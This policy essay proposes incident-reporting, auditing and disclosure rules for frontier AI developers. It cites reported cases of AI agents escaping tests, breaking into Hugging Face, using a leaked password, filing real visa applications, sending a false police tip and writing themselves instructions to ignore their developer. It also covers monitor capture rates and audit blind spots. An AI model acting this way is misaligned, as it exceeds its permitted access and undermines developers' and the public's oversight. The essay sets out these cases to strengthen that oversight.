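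Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Under the present reporting threshold, the summary may often be empty. A high threshold makes sense for an emergency office that needs to know when to send help, but much less for a legislature that wants to learn whether models are becoming more dangerous.

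Very broad reporting duties produce many reports, but the totals mostly reflect how closely organizations look for incidents. Reporting rates vary widely among English hospitals and are a poor guide to their safety. Similarly, an AI developer's count would rise if it monitored more of its runs.

US mines must report a fixed list of dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. This is the most encouraging precedent, because near misses on the list predicted deaths, though only weakly. But the list has a serious gap, since it leaves out events such as a truck narrowly missing a miner.

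### Who decides what qualifies

A rule's wording also determines how much room a company has to decide that the rule doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that staff investigate a possible incident and the company then determines whether the law requires a report. This is normal, since US employers also decide which injuries belong in the federal log. But employers have to answer fairly plain questions, such as whether a cut needed stitches. Lawyers could disagree in good faith about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, and a company that wants to protect its share price will tend to be persuaded by the narrower reading.

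Reporting triggers are better if an outsider can check them. A mine fire, for example, must be reported if it burns for more than half an hour. Similarly, AI developers might have to report when an agent uses a password its operator did not give it, or changes something on a computer outside its test.

The federal definition has a different problem, because it depends on what caused the action, which a developer may not know in the first days. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden on a web page has not caused a control incident. This distinction is useful for statistics, because a model that somebody tricked needs different repairs from one that misbehaved on its own. But if the duty to report also depends on the cause, the developer can wait for the investigation to finish, or blame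 an attacker and never report.

Which department handles an event can affect whether it is disclosed. Under its framework, OpenAI keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. This kind of sorting had already helped keep the German wiki posts out of public view. A reporting rule avoids this problem if its triggers apply no matter which team handles the event.

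### When the clock starts, and what the report contains

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Most reporting deadlines run from discovery, and by that measure the company was fairly quick. But the police had had the false tip in their files for more than two months, and they criticized the delay.

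A reporting deadline almost has to run from discovery, because developers can't report events they don't know about. But this favours the developer that monitors least, since it discovers the fewest events. Slow detection would be easier to see if every report gave the dates when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told the people affected. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the date of discovery, so the state can't tell from a report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline unless it asks for more.

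The state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep, which is LaRoche's main complaint. The federal guidance is stronger here, calling for developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, and look for root causes. A rule should also require each report to name the safeguards that were still working when the event ended.

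A detailed report takes time, so one due within 72 hours will mostly contain guesses. It makes more sense to ask for a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account a month or two later. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but it doesn't require them to.

### A rule in three parts

An official who must respond to an escape immediately needs a different reporting threshold from an analyst who wants to know whether escapes are becoming more common. A rule could set a separate reporting duty for each need, and a third for surprises.

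*Fast reports* would be due within 72 hours of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger. They would cover any death, injury or serious damage that a model causes, and any loss of containment. Containment is lost when a model, without instructions from its operator, acts on a real system outside its task or uses access that nobody gave it.

*Quarterly counts* would cover a short list of precursors, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, tampering with monitoring software, and secret communication between agents. With each count, developers would report the total number of runs and the number monitored, and give separate figures for tasks that had no legitimate solution. They would also re-check samples of older runs with their current monitor to correct for improvements in detection. All companies would need to use the same definitions, which refineries lack for their less serious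 events.

*Near-miss notes* would be free-form, with no quota or deadline, and nobody would add them up. They would cover events that the list's drafters didn't anticipate, as the drafters of the mining list didn't anticipate trucks.

The best test available is to sort known cases and see whether the results are sensible.

| Case | Treatment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get on the internet without permission, late May 2026 | Fast report |
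| Break-in at Hugging Face | Fast report |
| OpenAI's agents post on the German wiki | Fast report |
| Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site | Fast report |
| OpenAI model uses a leaked password | Fast report |
| OpenAI model writes itself instructions to ignore its developer | Quarterly count |
| Models try to escape in tests designed to provoke this | Quarterly count, listed separately |
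| OpenAI model invents earnings figures | No report |

The visa applications show why loss of containment has to include cases where no security is broken. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted that instead, without needing to hack anything. The department processed none of the applications, but the model had gone from a test to a government system without anyone telling it to, and it kept doing so from May to August.

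The case also shows the need for a counting rule. A company should cover twenty applications with one cause in a single report that states the number. Otherwise it could look twenty times worse than another company because its model repeated the same action.

The timing would have been good in the two OpenAI cases. The duty to report agents on the internet would have started in late May. If the person who browsed the German wiki from OpenAI's network on 21 June was an employee who realized what the posts were, a report would have been due by 24 June, ten weeks before the public found out.

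The number of fast reports also seems manageable. When California's governor announced new proposals in November, the announcement referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Axios reported a figure of tens of thousands in September, but that included failed attempts to get around a restriction, which would go in the quarterly counts instead. If developers did have to file thousands of fast reports, that would itself be alarming.

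The definitions were written with these cases in mind, which weakens the sorting exercise as a test. Nobody has tried such a rule, and the cases that would be hardest for it to classify haven't happened yet. The quarterly counts are the most speculative part, since nobody can yet check whether attempts to leave a sandbox predict a catastrophe. The argument for counting these attempts is that they are steps on a plausible path to losing control of a model.

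### The case for asking for less

Cost is the most common objection to a broad reporting duty, and the easiest to estimate. Suppose developers had to file 30,000 separate incident reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take about eight full-time staff. Investigating each for two days would take about 270. Employing eight people costs very little compared with training a frontier model, but a state emergency office is unlikely to get 270. Developers would also have costs, and those above California's computing threshold must report incidents even if they have little revenue. Quarterly counts avoid most of this expense, because software can produce them from logs that a careful developer already keeps.

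Because rules overlap, one breach could soon require reports to three states, the EU and the federal government, each with a different form and deadline. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers can then follow that instead of the state's reporting rules. A developer that does so breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary guidance could become binding on it.

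A better objection is that a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. OpenAI's on-call staff had the right alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Someone at a state agency, with less context, is unlikely to do better if the report arrives among hundreds of others. This is the main reason to keep the fast category narrow. It also counts against the White House AI task force's demand in October that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Without a definition of an incident, a cautious company would report everything and a less cautious one very little.

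Some reports are also dangerous to share, because an accurate description of how an agent escaped a sandbox can help an attacker, especially while another company still has the same hole. OpenAI's framework lets security obligations delay the details of a case for this reason. That is a fair reason to delay publication, but the authorities need to know early because the hole may still be open. Candid reports can also help people who want to sue the developer, so how much developers disclose will depend partly on who can read the reports.

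The remaining objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the free-market think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support, finding no stable scientific consensus on many questions that a rule about safe development would have to settle.

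Both points are stronger against rules on how to build models than against rules on what to report. A developer can tell the state that an agent escaped without anyone having agreed on how to prevent escapes. If anything, uncertainty is a reason to collect reports. Ziosi and a dozen co-writers (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench bad policies, and waiting may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out, because it is supposed to generate the evidence for later rules. They add that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the state office that receives the reports.)

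The objection has some force for definitions. The gap in the mining list suggests that a poor list of precursors could last for decades, and few governments have a tested list to copy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work.

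### Revising the definitions

The practical answer is to write a list of reportable incidents now and make it easy to change. SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but not of "critical safety incident", which determines what companies must report. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers.

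Several parties have pushed to change that definition. In August 2026, OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, the state released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They also include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, and authority to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

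A power to shut down models depends on wider reporting, because an official needs to hear about an escape while the model is still running, and under the present definition the report would often come too late. Wider reporting would be worth having even if the legislature rejected the rest of the package. The smallest useful amendment would add loss of containment to the events that developers must report and put the whole list under the same yearly review as the other definitions. Officials could then add a precursor that keeps turning up in near-miss notes, and drop one if they learn nothing from two years of counts.

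## Checking AI developers' reports and deciding who sees them

A reporting rule works only for events that a developer notices and admits to. An outsider has to look through the developer's transcripts to find the others.

### Searching for events that nobody reported

An auditor can check a developer's incident log with the method that reviewers use on hospital charts. The auditor takes the full list of the developer's runs, picks some at random, searches them for events that the rule covers, and checks whether each event is in the log. If the auditor searches 2,000 runs out of a million and finds 20 reportable events, 5 of which are in the log, the estimated capture rate is 25%.

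With only 20 events, the true capture rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The auditor can narrow this range without reading more transcripts, because the number of logged events is known exactly. Suppose the log contains 2,500 events from the whole million runs. The sample contained 15 events that were missing from the log, which implies about 7,500 missing events in total, and probably between 4,200 and 12,400. Adding the 2,500 logged events gives a total of 6,700 to 14,900, so the log probably captured between 17% and 37% of all events.

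The estimate is reliable only if the list of runs is complete. OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests, so a sample of monitored runs would have missed the Hugging Face breach. An auditor can check the list against the company's records of computing power. If the listed runs account for only 80% of the computing, the sample leaves out the other fifth. Missing transcripts can also distort the estimate. If the developer can't produce 100 of the 2,000 transcripts, and each of those contained an unreported event, the capture rate would be 4% (5 of 120) instead of 25%. That assumption is too harsh for an honest company, but it shows why an auditor can't ignore missing transcripts.

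Reviewers should decide whether a run contains a reportable event before they see the log, so that the developer's judgement doesn't influence theirs. They will still miss some events, probably often the same ones the developer missed, so 25% is more likely to be too high than too low. The range is also too narrow if many of the 20 events share one cause, such as a trick that agents passed to each other in a single evening.

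Random sampling is poor at finding rare events. If one run in 100,000 contained a reportable event, a sample of 2,000 would have only a 2% chance of including one. The auditor can read a larger share of the riskier runs, such as those on tasks with no legitimate solution, and correct for this when estimating the total. For example, an auditor who reads one risky run in 10 and one ordinary run in 1,000 would count each event from a risky run as 10 events and each event from an ordinary run as 1,000.

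### How deep an audit goes

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit for AI developers. The paper's cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access to logs | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | None specified; mainly access to the model and selected documents | Any deliberate concealment |
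| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, plus information on past incidents | Problems in systems outside the samples, secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and computing records, with authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, examined by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

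Measuring a capture rate requires at least level 2, and the auditor has to choose the sample. At level 2, auditors assume that their sample is representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues propose random sampling of logs as a safeguard for the highest levels, but it seems practical at lower levels too. At an hour each, 2,000 transcripts would take one person about a year to read, and software could do much of the first reading.

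The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it said level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Several of its writers work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the paper openly describes what the cheaper audits would miss. It also says that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as financial auditors already do.

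### What Illinois and California require

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own statements to independent verification, but that description overstates the change for incident reports.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own process for identifying incidents, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor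 wouldn't have to look for unreported ones.

The auditor can see all "reasonably necessary" materials, though the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with redactions and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The text also guarantees state officials only a redacted copy. This is a serious weakness because the developer initially decides what to redact, and the officials may have no way to check its reasons.

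California's governor signed two AI audit laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for organizations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

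AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are now mandatory. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis from July, but the version that became law did not. Ziosi and co-writers describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government to verify their claims, but so far the law relies much more on trust than on verification.

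AB 1405 requires each audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A reader should start with that list. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce and others had earlier called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". These objections are a good reason to start with narrow tasks, such as checking a random sample of transcripts against a log, which depends far less on settled science than certifying that a model is safe.

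### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. AB 1405 also states that reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. But auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported much more truthfully under a system in which the plants no longer chose or paid them.

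The prospect of a job at the audited company can create the same problem as fees. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after their part ends.

Brundage and colleagues think separating the fee from the results is not enough, and they want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company. Anthropic has suggested government funding or a shared pool. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have a government centre license and discipline auditors and receive their results. Large developers would still hire an auditor themselves, twice a year.

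The small number of AI developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five equally large developers would get 20% of its fees from each.

Illinois or California could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a fund, the state would assign auditors at random from a register, and a second firm would re-read perhaps 200 of the 2,000 transcripts. Re-checking should work better than it did in Gujarat because both firms would read the same transcripts, whereas a plant's smoke could change between two visits.

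### The case for confidential reports

Under SB 53, most of what developers tell the state stays confidential. California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, or employee reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The anonymized yearly summaries, which start in January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Illinois has similar exemptions, and its yearly reports start in 2029.

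Other developers are not on the list of recipients, although they may have the same weakness in their own systems. A 1974 plane crash shows the danger of not warning others in the same industry. A United Airlines crew approaching Washington, DC, misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed and descended too early. They survived, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made much the same mistake at the same place and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

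The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots had reason not to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a name and contact details on a detachable strip.
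2. NASA's analysts may call for more details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and send the strip back.
3. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and puts a selection of the reports in a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it waives the penalty, provided that the person reported within 10 days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents get no protection.

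The aviation reporting system has received around two million reports, so people in a heavily regulated industry will evidently describe their own mistakes if the reports go to someone other than the regulator. It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and navigation also improved, and there is no similar country without such a system to use as a comparison.

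Some of the design would work for AI. An engineer who left a sandbox open could tell a neutral body, which would warn other developers about the flaw without naming anyone. SB 53's reporting section separates learning from accidents and punishing people for them less clearly, because it offers no immunity and lets officials forward reports to other agencies.

AI developers' reports would be much harder to anonymize than reports in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. A description of agents breaking into a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news. Immunity is also easier to justify for a tired pilot than for a company that left its tests unmonitored to meet a release date. Immunity should therefore cover individuals who report promptly, but the company should remain liable for failing to report serious events or fix known faults.

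### The case for publication

Confidential reports help people who already have the power to act on them, and publishing the reports lets everyone else check whether those people acted. Publicity seems to have made US mines safer, and outsiders revealed both the German wiki posts and Texas A&M's unreported laboratory incidents. A public records request exposed the Texas A&M incidents, but such requests don't cover a private AI developer's files, and SB 53 also exempts the incident reports that the state holds.

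Outsiders can use published documents to check whether a developer keeps its commitments, as a complaint about OpenAI in September 2026 shows. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-6 Astra or for the two GPT-5.6 releases before it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

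OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

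Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading the documents OpenAI published with each model. The Midas Project's analysis alleges that their absence breaks the law, but it is not a legal ruling. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control without publishing the result, or it may not have assessed it under the new framework. An auditor could find out by asking for the assessments and checking whether they were completed before each release. Outsiders know to ask for them only because the framework was published.

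The arguments for secrecy and publication apply to different records, so a rule doesn't have to choose one for everything. One workable division would be:

| Record | State officials | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an escape or break-in | Immediately, in full | Technical details within days | Named account once the hole is closed, with a fixed latest date |
| Quarterly counts | In full | Same as the public | With the share of runs monitored and the audited capture rate |
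| Near-miss notes | Lessons only, from a neutral body | Lessons only | Lessons only |
| Audit report | Unredacted | Same as the public | Redacted, with a reason for each redaction |

The fixed date in the first row matters because a developer could otherwise keep an embarrassing incident secret by leaving the repair unfinished.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees see what happens every day, so they may notice problems that an auditor, who sees a sample a few times a year, would miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which shaped SB 53, recommended protecting whistleblowers as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent, along with third-party evaluations and public information sharing.

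SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, tell the person who made a report each month what they are doing about it, and brief their directors every quarter.

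Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who tests models is not an employee, and it is unclear whether the definition covers an engineer who notices strange network traffic during other work. Illinois also has confidential channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the Senate's text defines eligible employees the same way.

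Whether the law protects a whistleblower also depends on the subject of the warning. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests, but at the time they might have struggled to show a specific danger of a catastrophe as large as SB 53 requires. California's general whistleblower law protects many more workers, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law. Leaving a test unmonitored may not be a breach unless the developer's framework promised monitoring. A better rule would protect anyone who works on or tests the models, including contractors, when they warn about any event or missing safeguard on the reporting list.

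### Numbers that should never be a score

Once officials have these records, somebody will want to rank the developers. Most of the available numbers would reward the wrong behaviour.

| Number | How a developer could improve it without becoming safer |
|---|---|
| Incidents recorded | Monitor fewer runs |
| Monitoring alerts | Make the monitor less sensitive |
| Near-miss notes | Discourage staff from writing them, or demand a quota if more notes count as better |
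| Concerns raised by employees | Frighten the employees |
| Escape attempts in tests designed to provoke them | Design easier tests |

The last row would be especially harmful, because developers learn most from the tests their models fail. A low number of employee concerns would not be reassuring either, as the lack of hotline complaints from Upper Big Branch showed.

Suppose two developers do the same amount of work. The first records 2,500 events with a capture rate of 25%, so about 10,000 occurred. The second records 1,000 with a capture rate of 8%, so about 12,500 occurred. Ranking developers by recorded events would make the second look much safer and penalize the first for monitoring more thoroughly. The easiest way for the first to improve its rank would be to switch off some of its monitors.

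It is better to reward an independently measured capture rate, since the easiest way to raise it is to find and record more events. But the rate is still too imprecise for ranking developers, because one with 5 of 20 sampled events in its log and one with 8 of 20 could easily have the same true rate. It would work better as a minimum standard. If a state required developers to record at least half of their reportable events, the developer with 5 of 20 would fail, because even the top of the range for its true rate is 37%.
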